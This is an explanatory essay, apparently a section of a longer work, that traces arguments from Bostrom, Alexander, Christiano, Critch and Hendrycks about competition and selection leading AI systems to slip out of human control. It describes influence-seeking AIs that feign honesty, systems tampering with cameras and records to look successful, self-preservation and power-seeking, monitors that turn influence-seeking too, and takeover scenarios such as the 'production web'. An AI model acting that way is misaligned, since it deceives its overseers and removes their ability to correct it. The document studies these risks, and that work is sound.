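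Property rights could also keep poverty from spreading. Bostrom imagined clans that choose how many children or copies to have. If each clan pays for its own, the clans that multiply without limit become poor and the others stay rich. If governments keep sharing wealth among all newcomers, everyone ends up at subsistence. One reader in the group proposed giving each family of copies one vote and one income, regardless of its size. Another replied that a less efficient family would still have to defend its share against more efficient ones, and that a power able to enforce the rule on all of them would be a singleton.

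The digital workers might matter more than the humans, because there could be so many more of them. An employer could train one good worker and then make millions of copies. Deleting a tired copy each evening and starting a rested one from a saved state might be cheaper than letting the copy sleep, so many copies would live for a single day. Investors would choose to copy workers who were loyal and did not mind such short lives. Bostrom doubted that it would matter much whether these workers were slaves or employees, since employees on subsistence wages would have nothing left to spend either.

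Owners could adjust these workers' moods, so whether the workers would be happy depends on which mood gets the most work done. Bostrom thought that joyful eagerness might be best for most jobs, in which case their lives could be wonderful. But he could find no good reason to rule out that a sullen fear of making mistakes would be more productive.

### Nobody to benefit

Bostrom then repeated his 2004 scenario, in which minds hand over their faculties to specialised modules until nobody is conscious, and called the result a "Disneyland without children". This outcome is easier to reach in the book than in the 2004 version, because he now expected the era of uploads to be brief. AI systems designed from scratch would replace them, and those systems might lack feelings from the start.

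Two weeks before "Meditations on Moloch", Alexander discussed this passage in *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland* (2014). He was surer than Bostrom that competition among minds able to edit themselves would remove love, art and everything else that gave no competitive advantage. But he saw one faint hope. If the competitors became tiny, fast and completely predictable, their economy would behave like a new kind of physics. Self-copying patterns might form in it, as they can in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells switching on and off by simple rules. Those patterns might evolve and eventually become conscious. Alexander warned readers that the post ended in "total crackpottery", and he gave no reason to expect this second evolution to turn out well.

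In *Moloch*, a reply to the essay, the AI risk researcher Stuart Armstrong argued that unconscious workers need not be a disaster. If humans and humanlike uploads owned the economy, and engineers could build its workers without harming anyone, the economy would resemble one that runs on today's machines. He concluded that a little coordination could turn some of the nightmares into much better futures. Hanson did not accept that a world of busy uploads was a nightmare. He compared its critics to parents thinking of disowning a child, and asked them to study their descendants' lives in detail before deciding. His advice applies to conscious descendants, however strange, but not to a future without conscious beings.

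### Would a single power form later?

Bostrom thought a world of many powers might not last. After machines first matched humans, a further breakthrough could give one project a decisive lead. Even a lead of a few days might be enough if research ran thousands of times faster than it does now. But spies could cancel this advantage by spreading discoveries just as fast.

Organisations might also grow until one of them dominated. Large firms and states waste effort because their members pursue their own interests. Bostrom cited an argument by the researcher Carl Shulman that selection would favour "superorganisms", groups of uploads willing to sacrifice themselves for the group. Such a group would need little supervision and could delete workers it no longer needed.

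The remaining route is a treaty. Competitors could gain a great deal by avoiding arms races and slowing the development of dangerous machines, but each would fear that the others were cheating. Inspectors might steal secrets or overlook a hidden programme. Bostrom was unsure whether new technology would make inspection easier, because digital minds could design a weapon or a better AI and leave little physical trace.

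### Submit, or build a Gardener

If competition tends towards a world without value, one response is to side with competition. The philosopher Nick Land used the name "Gnon", a scrambled abbreviation of "Nature and Nature's God", for the forces that punish societies when they ignore reality. According to Alexander, Land thought that societies decline when they support people who could never survive on their own, and that they should conform to Gnon instead.

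Alexander agreed that such forces exist but saw no reason to serve them. Some wasps lay their eggs in living, paralysed caterpillars, and the fact that this works for the wasps does not make it good. He thought that Land had missed the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom's claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. Whatever wins the competition may therefore be highly intelligent and still want nothing that a person would recognise as worthwhile. Submitting would not make anyone safe either, since those who gave up their values to compete could still lose to the next competitor. A blogger called Hurlock had accused people like Alexander of hubris for wanting to rule the universe. Alexander admitted the ambition, but thought it greater hubris to expect blind forces to spare anyone who obeyed them.

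Alexander's remedy was a "Gardener", a superintelligence with human values that would rule over everything and permanently suppress competition. He thought this was possible because an AI that could design a better AI might improve so quickly that it left all rivals far behind. He expected humanity to be "super-doomed" if several systems did so at once. In late 2026 no company had the lead his plan requires.

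Under this plan, the singleton could also create the kind of uninhabited world it was supposed to prevent. Alexander recognised that an AI might turn the universe into paper clips because its makers had given it the wrong goal. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described a less obvious failure. An AI told to fill the universe with pleasure might remove memory, perception and anything else it considered unnecessary. If it was wrong about what produces pleasure, nothing in that universe would feel anything.

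Even an AI that did exactly as its owners wished could make a tyranny permanent. Shulman, whom Bostrom quoted on this point, described a state that staffs its police and army with copies of one loyal mind and replaces each copy before its views can drift. There could be one such officer for every other resident. A government could use them to protect a liberal constitution or to maintain a permanent totalitarian state. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research group Forethought, therefore lists a takeover by the people who control superintelligence as a separate risk from a takeover by AI. Bostrom had raised the danger of a bad singleton in 2005. Alexander would reply that the alternative is certain ruin, so the strength of his case for a Gardener depends on how sure anyone can be of that ruin.

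### "Moloch" becomes a name for the AI race

In March 2023 Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, organised an open letter that asked companies for a six-month pause in developing AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. He discussed the letter on episode *#371* of the Lex Fridman Podcast, and the episode notes list "Meditations on Moloch" directly after Tegmark's own book. The name Moloch came up so often that one listener set out to learn what it meant (Arkimedz, 2023, *Understanding Moloch*). The letter gathered more than 30,000 signatures, but the companies did not pause. Six months later, Tegmark told The Guardian (2023) that executives had kept going because they were locked in a "race to the bottom".

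Liv Boeree, a former poker champion, used the word in a similarly broad sense on the podcast Clearer Thinking, where she illustrated Moloch with arms races and called it "the God of unhealthy competition". In this sense Moloch no longer requires natural selection. Executives who would all prefer to slow down can keep racing with their values unchanged, as governments do when they stockpile missiles. The race is a choice trap, so an agreement could still end it.

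### Can the labs coordinate?

By late 2026 the two leading American labs had each slowed down without a general agreement. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models in September to work on safety and security, and Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, had called in September for slower development, and OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, agreed. Companies at the front of a race can evidently give up some advantage without collapsing, but this doesn't show that they could do so for years.

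OpenAI wanted a common standard for this reason. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. Altman and Brockman said that the September pause had a "real competitive cost" and that OpenAI was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

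Their proposal is almost the reverse of Alexander's. They wanted many companies to compete under shared rules, with no single winner. They also warned that humans could lose control of even a perfectly aligned AI, whereas Alexander wanted to hand control to such a system.

A shared limit needs a metric, and OpenAI suggested perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word. It is the reciprocal of the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, and lower is better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed this on 22 November. He wanted developers to stop at an agreed level until they could monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. But International Business Times' *OpenAI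 Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) noted that he did not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it.

The same article predicted that critics would question whether perplexity tracks the abilities that matter for safety. If it does not, labs could obey the limit and keep racing by other means.

Alexander argued that coordination requires an agreement and a way to enforce it, and a proposal from one company provides neither. Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI unit would have to accept the same measurements and limits, and a voluntary agreement might not hold without government backing. Republic World reported that Amodei has also called for laws requiring risk assessments, independent testing and oversight of advanced AI. Such laws could provide the enforcement, but only against developers within their jurisdiction.

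Bostrom's first premise, fast copying, matters more in these two works of 2014 than it did in 2004, when it explained how selection could act within years. It now also explains why abundance, slow reproduction and the market's need for people might all end, so a long record of survival under those conditions is less reassuring. The fifth premise, that what would be lost is worthwhile conscious life, remains, but Bostrom added the possibility of conscious workers whose lives are not worth living. That would be worse than an empty world, so preserving consciousness would not be enough.

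Alexander went further than Bostrom on the sixth premise, since he wanted someone to build the singleton that Bostrom had only said might be necessary. OpenAI's proposal does not refute that premise. A treaty that bound every developer and could stop anyone from cheating would nearly be a singleton itself, because Bostrom's definition covers treaty systems as well as rulers. Looser cooperation that restrained competition for decades would be evidence against the premise, but separate pauses and a proposal for shared limits fall well short of that.

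## Christiano and Critch: selection in training and in the economy

Bostrom and Alexander wrote largely about copied human minds. By 2019, however, most AI researchers were using machine learning, in which a training program adjusts a model's internal numbers, or parameters, until the model scores well on a task. Paul Christiano and Andrew Critch applied the worry about competition to these systems in LessWrong posts from 2019 and 2021, respectively. Christiano looked mainly at what training rewards, and Critch at competition among automated companies. In the comments on Critch's post, the two argued over whether the danger would remain if every AI did what its owner wanted.

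### Goals that are easy to measure

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano doubted that catastrophe would come from one malicious AI suddenly overpowering everyone. He described two other problems that he thought would matter most if researchers failed at intent alignment. He explained on the podcast AXRP (2021) that an AI is aligned in this sense if it is trying to do what people want.

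The first problem is that trial and error works better for goals that are easy to measure. Someone who wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob decide whether electing Alice would bring about the society he wants is harder, because there is no quick way to measure whether the help succeeded. Trial and error can likewise reduce reported crime or raise reported life satisfaction, but it is much less reliable at preventing crime or helping people live well. Christiano expected machine learning to widen this gap, because it can search enormous numbers of strategies for whatever raises a score.

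Companies would increasingly earn their profits by manipulating customers and influencing regulators. Police forces would make people feel safe by hiding failures and suppressing complaints. Advisers would persuade investors who wanted to improve the world that their money was doing so. For a while people could respond by choosing better measures, but eventually this would become too complicated for human reasoning, and they would hand the job to systems that also pursued something measurable.

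There might never be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong, partly because people really would be getting richer for a while. A country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. Christiano called this "going out with a whimper", and Bostrom had also used the word "whimper" in 2002.

Some recent observations fit the beginning of this story. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) describes models that try to appear successful and barely seem to try on tasks that are very hard to check, such as conceptual writing. These are impressions from using models of the Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 generation on individual tasks. Christiano's prediction is about whole institutions, and would come true only if people kept relying on such systems and failed to correct them.

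### Influence-seeking in training

Christiano's second problem is that training may produce systems that try to expand their own influence, as corrupt bureaucrats and growth-obsessed companies do. Training tries out a vast number of policies, which are rules for what to do in each situation, and refines those that score well. Suppose one policy understands the world well and seeks influence. As long as humans decide which systems to keep and use, its best strategy is to do its task well. It will therefore score as highly as a policy that simply aims to do the task.

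Christiano did not know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. Many different goals would give a system a reason to seek influence, while the goal its developers intend is a narrow target. But training changes a policy gradually, so a system might acquire roughly the right goal before it was sophisticated enough for influence-seeking to improve its score. He thought it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default, and possible but less likely that it would appear almost every time even if developers tried hard to avoid it.

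Developers would also find influence-seeking behavior hard to remove. If they give more responsibility to systems that seem honest, seeming honest becomes the best way to gain influence. They could use other AI systems as monitors, but training might make the monitors influence-seeking too.

Selection inside training differs from the selection in Bostrom's argument. In an economy of uploads, the types that acquire the most resources can make the most copies, so competition directly rewards acquiring resources. In training, developers choose what to reward. The standard method, gradient descent, calculates how to adjust each parameter slightly to improve the score, then makes those adjustments. A policy doesn't reproduce, and seeking influence gives it no advantage in training unless this helps it score well.

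An influence-seeking policy that scores exactly as well as an honest one in training has no advantage over it, so *s* would be zero in the formula for how fast one type overtakes another. Developers then get whichever kind training happens to reach, and they can't tell from the score which kind it is. Once the systems are in use, *s* may no longer be zero, because a system that seeks money, customers or computing power will often end up with more of them than one that doesn't. Selection of the kind Bostrom described can then begin.

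Christiano thought his concern applied both to gradient descent within one computer and to engineers improving an automated company by trial and error. But developers, unlike competitors in a market, can change what earns a high score. He later called natural selection a fairly weak analogy for training and thought animal breeding was closer, since people can deliberately shape the result.

At first, influence-seeking systems would make themselves useful. Now and then one would fail badly, as when an automated company takes its customers' money and disappears. If people dealt well with these small failures, they might never see a medium-sized one that would warn them of the danger. Eventually society would depend on so many automated systems that it couldn't recover if they failed together. A war or cyberattack might then start a cascade of failures, in which influence-seekers could gain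 more by taking control than by continuing to cooperate. Christiano called this "going out with a bang". The takeover could also happen quietly, if military leaders gave an order and no system obeyed it.

The researcher Richard Ngo objected that the most influential systems would have the most to lose from a catastrophe, and so would have reason to police one another. He compared the scenario to every world leader attempting a coup on the same day, which is possible but which nobody considers likely. Wei Dai, another commenter, replied that a joint failure doesn't require much coordination, and gave the example of early twentieth-century China, where many military commanders became warlords during the same period of breakdown.

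Christiano did not think either ending was the most likely outcome. In the comments he wrote that his median expectation was for people to solve intent alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe. On AXRP he guessed that the risk of failing to align AI makes the future 10 to 20 percent worse in expectation, a figure that includes the chance of success.

### The production web

Andrew Critch, a mathematician who had worked as an algorithmic stock trader, published *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* in March 2021. He told several stories in which AI leads to human extinction without any one person or machine being the cause. The main one is about a "production web" of automated companies:

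1. Technology firms sell AI "management assistants" that recommend more profitable decisions. Managers soon let the software direct their staff, and companies that refuse to automate fall behind.
2. The most automated companies make deals fastest, so they trade more and more with one another. Between them they cover materials, construction, utilities and robotic manufacturing, and eventually they need nothing from companies outside the web.
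3. One company develops software that can do engineering, including upgrades to the management assistant. Within a few years, machines have replaced nearly all the human workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.
4. Goods become very cheap. The companies switch to digital currencies because banks are too slow, and regulators lose the records they relied on. Even board members can't tell whether the companies serve people or merely appease them. Antitrust law is no help, because it looks for harm to consumers and consumers are doing well.
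5. People finally agree that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival. By then the facilities are well defended, and everyone depends on them for basic needs.
6. The companies gradually use up or destroy things that humans need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

Critch then told versions of the story with different details but the same ending. In one version, companies automate engineering before management. In another, banks automate too, and regulators demand regular reports on what the companies spend and why. Some countries use looser rules to attract the companies and grow rich, so the stricter countries relax their own rules or lose importance. In the fastest version, software organisations do business with almost every major company within five months, and in the second year they start to cover the Earth with factories that build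 more factories.

Critch called a pattern of this kind a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning that it tends to play out regardless of which agents carry out which steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if something distracts one person, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because different people can lead at different times. Persuading the whole group to eat elsewhere may be easier than persuading one member to stay away. Similarly, Critch thought that aligning or shutting down one company's AI might not stop the production web, and might even be harder than changing the conditions under which all the companies compete.

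Such a process persists because feedback corrects departures from it. In the production web, that feedback is competition, since a company that keeps its human managers loses business until it automates or closes. The story therefore contains both kinds of multipolar trap, because some owners give in and others go out of business. Critch listed "Meditations on Moloch" among earlier work on such processes, and several colleagues had told him that his stories reminded them of it.

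Some of these processes involve no natural selection. Critch imagined two countries that deter each other by threatening total retaliation. One country's warning system malfunctions, and the resulting war kills everyone. The outcome is the same whether the system launches the weapons itself or gives false information to an officer who has instructions to launch them. A robust process can also be beneficial, and Critch endorsed a proposed market in which regulators would compete to find good ways of controlling AI risks.

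A reviewer who admired the post thought Critch had assumed too much efficiency, since large firms can remain inefficient for a long time and customers may resist automation. Mowshowitz had made much the same objection to Alexander in 2019. The objection doesn't rule out the production web, but weaker competition would give people more time to interrupt it.

### Would it be enough to align each AI with its owner?

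Christiano replied that the production web seemed to consist of misaligned AIs. He asked why a company would pursue production at its shareholders' expense if the AIs running it wanted what the shareholders wanted. Such a company, he argued, would automate, trade and invest as efficiently as its rivals, but it would still pay out the proceeds when the shareholders asked. An aligned chief executive would explain to the board where things were heading. If food and oxygen were running out, aligned AIs would work as hard to secure them as they did to build factories.

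Critch answered that alignment comes in degrees. He pictured an automated chief executive that meets its board regularly to check that it is doing what they want. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to act without holding them. The AI may warn that its decisions will fit the board's wishes less well, but the board tells it to proceed anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they fail to negotiate an agreement. The owners have collectively lost control, even though each AI has followed its instructions.

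Small errors can add up over many decisions. Critch pointed out that 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is very far from 1 (it is about 4 × 10<sup>−44</sup>). The comparison works only if errors compound and nobody corrects them, and Christiano and Critch disagreed about whether anyone would correct them.

Christiano considered the AI in this example plainly misaligned. It keeps the board content with each decision while drifting further from what the board wants, and preventing this is one of the main aims of alignment research. Part of the disagreement was therefore about the word "aligned", but there was also the factual question of how much speed a company must give up to keep its AI faithful. If an AI can understand and respect its owners' wishes without constant meetings, a board has little reason to accept anything less, but competition will push boards to drop slow human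 checks if faithfulness always requires them.

Carl Shulman, whose work on superorganisms Bostrom had cited, took Christiano's side and extended the argument to governments. He put the annual output of the United States, its NATO allies and Japan at more than $40 trillion and China's at more than $14 trillion, out of a world total of more than $130 trillion. These powers regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction. Honest AI advisers would warn their leaders that they and everyone else were about to die. There are few enough major powers to bargain with one another, and they are rich enough to accept the cost of slowing down. Shulman allowed that this could change if AI let tiny firms or countries match the superpowers. He also thought the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks even with aligned advisers, though they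 probably wouldn't.

Critch was less confident. He thought there was at least a 10 percent chance that two or more cultures would gradually give up control of their technology this century until humans went extinct, and no more than about a 3 percent chance of a takeover by a single power. He had lowered both estimates considerably over the previous three years because computer scientists had begun to discuss such outcomes more openly and governments were pressing to regulate the industry.

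Good advice might also fail if the AIs negotiate badly. Stefan Torges (2021), in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, argued that aligning several powerful systems does not do enough to address the risk of catastrophic bargaining failures among them. In the discussion of Critch's post, one commenter imagined military AIs that sincerely but mistakenly advise their governments to make automatic threats. Shulman replied that an AI powerful enough to be given such authority should be able to forecast the danger. The commenter thought leaders might trust it anyway because it had done well at other tasks.

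### What does it cost to keep human values?

Critch worried that organisations that aim only to acquire more resources would outcompete those that also want, for example, people to have good relationships with their children. Christiano questioned this, arguing that people who care about human welfare can invest just as shrewdly and later spend the returns on what they value. His argument is close to his earlier strategy-stealing assumption.

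Consumption slows the growth of wealth, but Christiano thought the effect was tiny. He estimated that if the average investor saves 99 percent of income and one person saves 95 percent, that person's share of the world's wealth falls by about half while the economy grows 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to the fraction saved, the loss is smaller, about 31 percent. Keeping people safe and comfortable would require only a small part of such an economy. He thought this kind of competition would most obviously cause harm through war, or through a race into space without secure property rights. He wanted to discuss the treaties that humans, or aligned machines acting for them, would try to arrange to avoid such conflicts.

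Critch agreed that supporting humans would take few resources in the long run, but he was more concerned about the early period, when small advantages in speed could accumulate without alarming anyone. He also suggested that groups with one simple aim, such as maximising production, might cooperate more easily than groups with complicated human values. Christiano asked for an example, arguing that an American manufacturer that freely shares its methods with a Chinese one loses profits, so competition should select against sharing. Critch replied that two monopolies could agree to charge each other less if both benefited. But companies that serve their shareholders could make the same agreement, so this doesn't explain why production-maximisers would win.

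By the end of the exchange, Christiano and Critch were closer in their views than their posts suggest. The researcher Rohin Shah wrote that Critch's "production web" story depends on failures of both alignment and coordination, and that greatly reducing either kind of failure would make it implausible. Critch agreed. He mainly wanted more researchers to work on cooperation, because he expected technology companies to pay for alignment work anyway. Christiano pointed out that in Critch's story these companies try but fail to make their systems do what they want.

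Christiano's answer assumes that someone can build aligned AI that stays competitive, that its warnings arrive in time and that people act on them. A week after Critch's post, Christiano published *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, in which society handles AI more competently than he expected and still loses control. Each machine looks for plans that humans will judge good in hindsight, and some machines tamper with cameras and records to make things look fine. He stressed that the failure came from what each machine was trying to do, not from interactions among machines that were trying to help people.

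Christiano later became more explicit about how badly people might respond. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, he called it "wishful thinking" to look at possible disasters and say "we wouldn't let that happen". This weakens any argument that relies on people heeding warnings, although leaders with trustworthy AI advisers would be better placed than leaders without them. He kept his diagnosis, and his 2023 talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* still concerned misaligned AIs in a world too complex for humans to follow.

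### Which premises the two posts keep

Neither post's argument depends on Bostrom's first premise, fast copying. Christiano replaced it with training, which can search through many policies without any of them reproducing. In most versions of Critch's story, companies adopt the same software, and factories multiply the way Bostrom's uploads do only in the fastest version. Critch also thought such processes could arise at any speed.

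Christiano and Critch both kept a form of the second premise, that variation is unavoidable. Critch assumed that some company would always automate further and some country would always loosen its rules. Christiano was less certain, since he did not know how often training would produce influence-seekers.

Christiano and Critch differ most over the third premise, that valued traits reduce competitiveness. Critch argued that human control slows a company, so rivals that give it up outcompete it. Christiano's first problem is similar, because methods that raise a measurable score outperform human reasoning about what is worth wanting. But he denied that caring about people has to be a serious handicap. He attributed the handicap to the difficulty of alignment, which better research could reduce.

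Both posts keep the fourth premise, that no one can escape the competition by opting out alone. In Christiano's post, cautious states fall behind economically and militarily, and in Critch's, strict regulators lose importance.

Christiano and Critch did not use the fifth premise, that what would be lost is worthwhile conscious life. They feared that humans would lose control of their future or die. Neither discussed in his post whether the machines would be conscious, and Critch's ending would be just as fatal for humanity if the machines running every automated company were conscious and happy.

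Neither Christiano nor Critch concluded that only a singleton can prevent the outcome. Christiano hoped that many owners of aligned AIs could make agreements, and Critch wanted new ways for companies and countries to cooperate. However, a treaty that bound every competitor might itself amount to a singleton.

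## Hendrycks's 2023 argument that natural selection favours selfish AIs

Christiano considered natural selection a fairly weak analogy for the way developers train one AI system. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organisation, was about the whole population of AI systems. Companies and armed forces build many systems, copy the ones that do well and abandon the rest, and Hendrycks argued that the population literally evolves as a result.

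Hendrycks argued from the premises that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour and that it may be a dominant force in AI development, because competition weakens whatever safety measures people apply. He concluded that the most influential AIs will probably be selfish, and that humans could lose control of their future to them. The "probably" is slightly too strong, because the second premise is only that natural selection may be a dominant force. His lecture slides, also titled *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, open with the stronger claim that natural selection will dominate.

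Hendrycks calls an organism or program selfish if it behaves in ways that spread its own information at others' expense, with or without intent. A male lion that kills a rival's cubs can mate sooner with their mother, so he leaves more cubs of his own, whether or not he intends to. By the same standard, which is broad enough to cover a power loom, an AI that takes over a task and leaves people jobless has behaved selfishly even if it doesn't know what a human is.

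The definition also separates selfishness from motive. Parents who love their children spread their own genes by looking after them, so their care is selfish in this sense, though not in the ordinary one. If people kept copying AIs that sincerely cared about them and shut down the rest, sincere care would spread an AI's information and so would also count as selfish. Hendrycks writes in *Evolutionary Pressures*, part of his later textbook *AI Safety Book*, that individual organisms can evolve to be altruistic towards relatives but that selection on information has no similar mechanism. With selfishness defined this way, the claim that selection favours it is close to true by definition. The claim that needs support is that AIs will spread at the expense of humans.

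### How AIs meet the Lewontin conditions

Hendrycks expected variation because he expected many AIs. He thought this more plausible than a single system jumping almost overnight from incompetence to mastery of everything. Customers want assistants adapted to their own needs, and armies and companies want different things. Engineers have also found that combining several different models usually gives more accurate answers than using one. Humans might add useful variety for a while, but he thought they would eventually contribute as little as toddlers on a jury of adults.

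Retention, Hendrycks's term for heredity, does not require AIs to have offspring. A developer can adapt an old model, or train a new one from scratch with the architecture, data and training environments that worked last time. One AI can imitate another's behaviour or write training data for a successor. Ideas also persist without chromosomes, as when chemistry grew out of alchemy. More recently, Google's Chrome displaced Microsoft's Internet Explorer, and Microsoft's current browser, Edge, is based on the same underlying technology as Chrome. He added that retention holds even when change is very fast, as long as each version resembles the one before it.

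Hendrycks was too quick to treat any similarity between versions as enough to meet Lewontin's heredity condition. If every laboratory based next year's models on the same published design, regardless of which of this year's models had done best, the new models would resemble the old ones, but no trait would spread. Selection requires the differences between models to persist. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) therefore treats the heredity condition as a correlation between parents and offspring. AIs probably meet this stricter condition too, since developers build on their own successes and imitate those of their rivals.

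Differences in fitness are the easiest condition to establish, because some AIs clearly have more users, copies and imitators than others. Identifying the traits that cause these differences is harder.

### The traits he expected to spread

An AI is more likely to spread if it is useful or merely seems useful. Trainers reward answers they believe are true, even when those answers are false, so an AI that knows more than its trainers may learn to tell people what they expect to hear.

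Self-preservation can spread among AIs without any of them fearing death. If one system is easy to switch off and another has become part of a company's daily operations, the company will probably keep the second. Power-seeking can spread because an AI with more money and influence achieves more for its owner, who then has a reason to keep using it. Both traits can spread even if nobody wants a dangerous AI, as long as customers judge AIs by their results.

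The last trait is weak constraints. Hendrycks compared an AI told never to break the law with one told not to get caught breaking it. The second has all the first one's options and some more, so he expected it to do better on average. But a bank that has to pay its own fines might prefer an AI that it could verify to be law-abiding, so the outcome depends on how well buyers and regulators can inspect AIs. Hendrycks was pessimistic about this. He cited the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who argued that human societies have punished aggressive and deceitful people for thousands of generations without eliminating these tendencies, because such people behave well when others are watching.

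Hendrycks cited the history of AI as evidence that competition already erodes safety. With each advance, developers gave up some transparency or control in return for performance. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that engineers could read. AlphaZero, two decades later, started with only the rules of the game and learned by playing against itself, and its reasoning was much harder to follow. Large language models then acquired abilities that their developers had neither planned nor predicted, such as explaining how to build a bomb.

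This is good evidence that competition can remove a safety property that reduces performance, but not that competition produces deception or a desire for power. Researchers have since looked for that effect in tests on actual models. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), which reports one such experiment, describes the earlier arguments as largely abstract.

### The Price equation and a worked case

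Hendrycks said that the Price equation formally justifies all three conditions, but he didn't write it out. George Price, who had been a chemist and a science journalist before he took up evolutionary theory, published it in 1970. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, gives it in this form:

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w*Δ*z*)

Here *z* is the amount of some trait that an individual has, and *z̄* is the population's average. An individual's relative fitness, *w*, is its contribution to the next generation divided by the average contribution. Δ*z* is the change in the trait from an individual to its successors. The covariance term is the part of the population's change due to selection, and it is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more successors. The other term is the part due to transmission, which is the average of Δ*z* weighted by fitness.

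Suppose that 1 percent of AIs cut corners on safety, and that users copy these AIs 10 percent more per generation than the rest. Let *z* be 1 for an AI that cuts corners and 0 for one that doesn't, so that the average is simply the corner-cutters' share, *p*. If successors always take after their predecessors, the transmission term is zero and the share grows each generation by

0.1*p*(1 − *p*) / (1 + 0.1*p*)

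In the first generation this is about a tenth of a percentage point. The ratio of corner-cutters to other AIs starts at 1 to 99 and is multiplied by 1.1 every generation, so the two groups are equal in size when 1.1<sup>*n*</sup> = 99, or after *n* = ln 99 / ln 1.1, about 48 generations.

| Generation | Share of AIs that cut corners |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 20 | 6% |
| 40 | 31% |
| 48 | 50% |
| 60 | 75% |
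| 96 | 99% |

The share seems to change little in the first 20 generations. It grows fastest, by about 2.4 percentage points a generation, when the population is evenly mixed, because *p*(1 − *p*) is largest then. Hendrycks cited a general result of this kind, Fisher's fundamental theorem, according to which the speed of adaptation is proportional to the amount of variation.

The transmission term can cancel this effect. Suppose that developers find and correct a fraction *u* of the corner-cutters' successors in every generation. Relative to the others, the corner-cutters now multiply by 1.1(1 − *u*) per generation, so they decline if *u* is more than one in eleven, or about 9 percent. If developers correct only 5 percent, the corner-cutters still spread, but their share levels off at 45 percent. Modest correction can therefore offset a 10 percent advantage if developers continue it indefinitely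 and the inspectors know what to look for. If cutting corners includes fooling the inspectors, *u* will be smaller.

How long 48 generations would last is very uncertain. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) treats a generation as one cycle of training and deployment, lasting roughly three months to a year, so 48 generations would take 12 to 48 years. Hendrycks imagined AIs modifying their own code hundreds or thousands of times an hour. If each change counted as a generation, then at a thousand an hour the corner-cutters would need less than three minutes. But a generation of selection also requires somebody, or some other AI, to find out which version works better and copy it more, and customers and courts can take months to react. AIs may also adapt by passing on improvements they have learned, which *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) calls Lamarckian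 inheritance and separates from ordinary selection.

### Is selection assured?

Hendrycks wrote that natural selection is assured wherever the Lewontin conditions hold, so the only open question is how intense it will be, "rather than whether catastrophic risk factors will emerge at all". He expected it to be intense if AIs adapt rapidly, if they are numerous and varied, or if companies or countries compete fiercely.

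He thought this put his argument on firmer ground than earlier accounts of AI risk, which in his view relied on some flaw in training or random failure to make an AI dangerous. An appendix to the paper sets the two views side by side, and these are some of the contrasts:

| Earlier accounts, as Hendrycks described them | His evolutionary account |
|---|---|
| The only AI that matters is in the top laboratory | Many AIs act in the world at once |
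| AIs will intend to disempower humanity | AIs can behave selfishly with or without intent |
| Any misalignment ends in doom | Some misalignment is inevitable |
| It is enough to align an AI with a person | Malicious agents and interactions among AIs matter too |
| Different goals lead AIs to seek the same means, such as power | Competition leads AIs towards the same goal, fitness |
| Researchers must find one airtight solution | Many social and technical measures can each reduce the risk |

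The left-hand column fits the story of a lone superintelligence that turns the world into paper clips. Hendrycks thought that such an AI would do badly among rivals that lacked its obsession. The column doesn't fairly represent everyone who had written on the subject, since Christiano and Critch had both described dangers from large numbers of AIs, and Critch had stressed their interactions.

Hendrycks argued that if AIs can edit their own values, the ones that come to value only their own spread will outcompete any that also value beauty, pleasure or friendship. He called this convergence on a single goal "fitness convergence". It is Bostrom's "All-Work-And-No-Fun" scenario with AIs in place of uploads.

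Even if selection is intense, the Lewontin conditions imply only that some traits will spread, not which ones. Selection among aircraft designs is severe because the American aviation regulator must approve each one, and stronger selection of that kind makes aircraft safer. Hendrycks himself reported that deaths in US commercial aviation had fallen by 95 percent in 20 years. In his appendix he restated the conditions more exactly, following Godfrey-Smith. A trait evolves by natural selection if it varies, if it helps to cause differences in how much information individuals leave behind, and if the variation can persist without "developmental bias", a systematic push in one direction between one version and the next. Whether selfishness helps an AI to spread is disputed, and developers supply a systematic push when they retrain and correct their models.

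The Price equation divides a change into selection and transmission, but it can't settle the matter because it doesn't predict the size of either. Gardner points out that the equation follows from definitions alone and so holds whatever happens.

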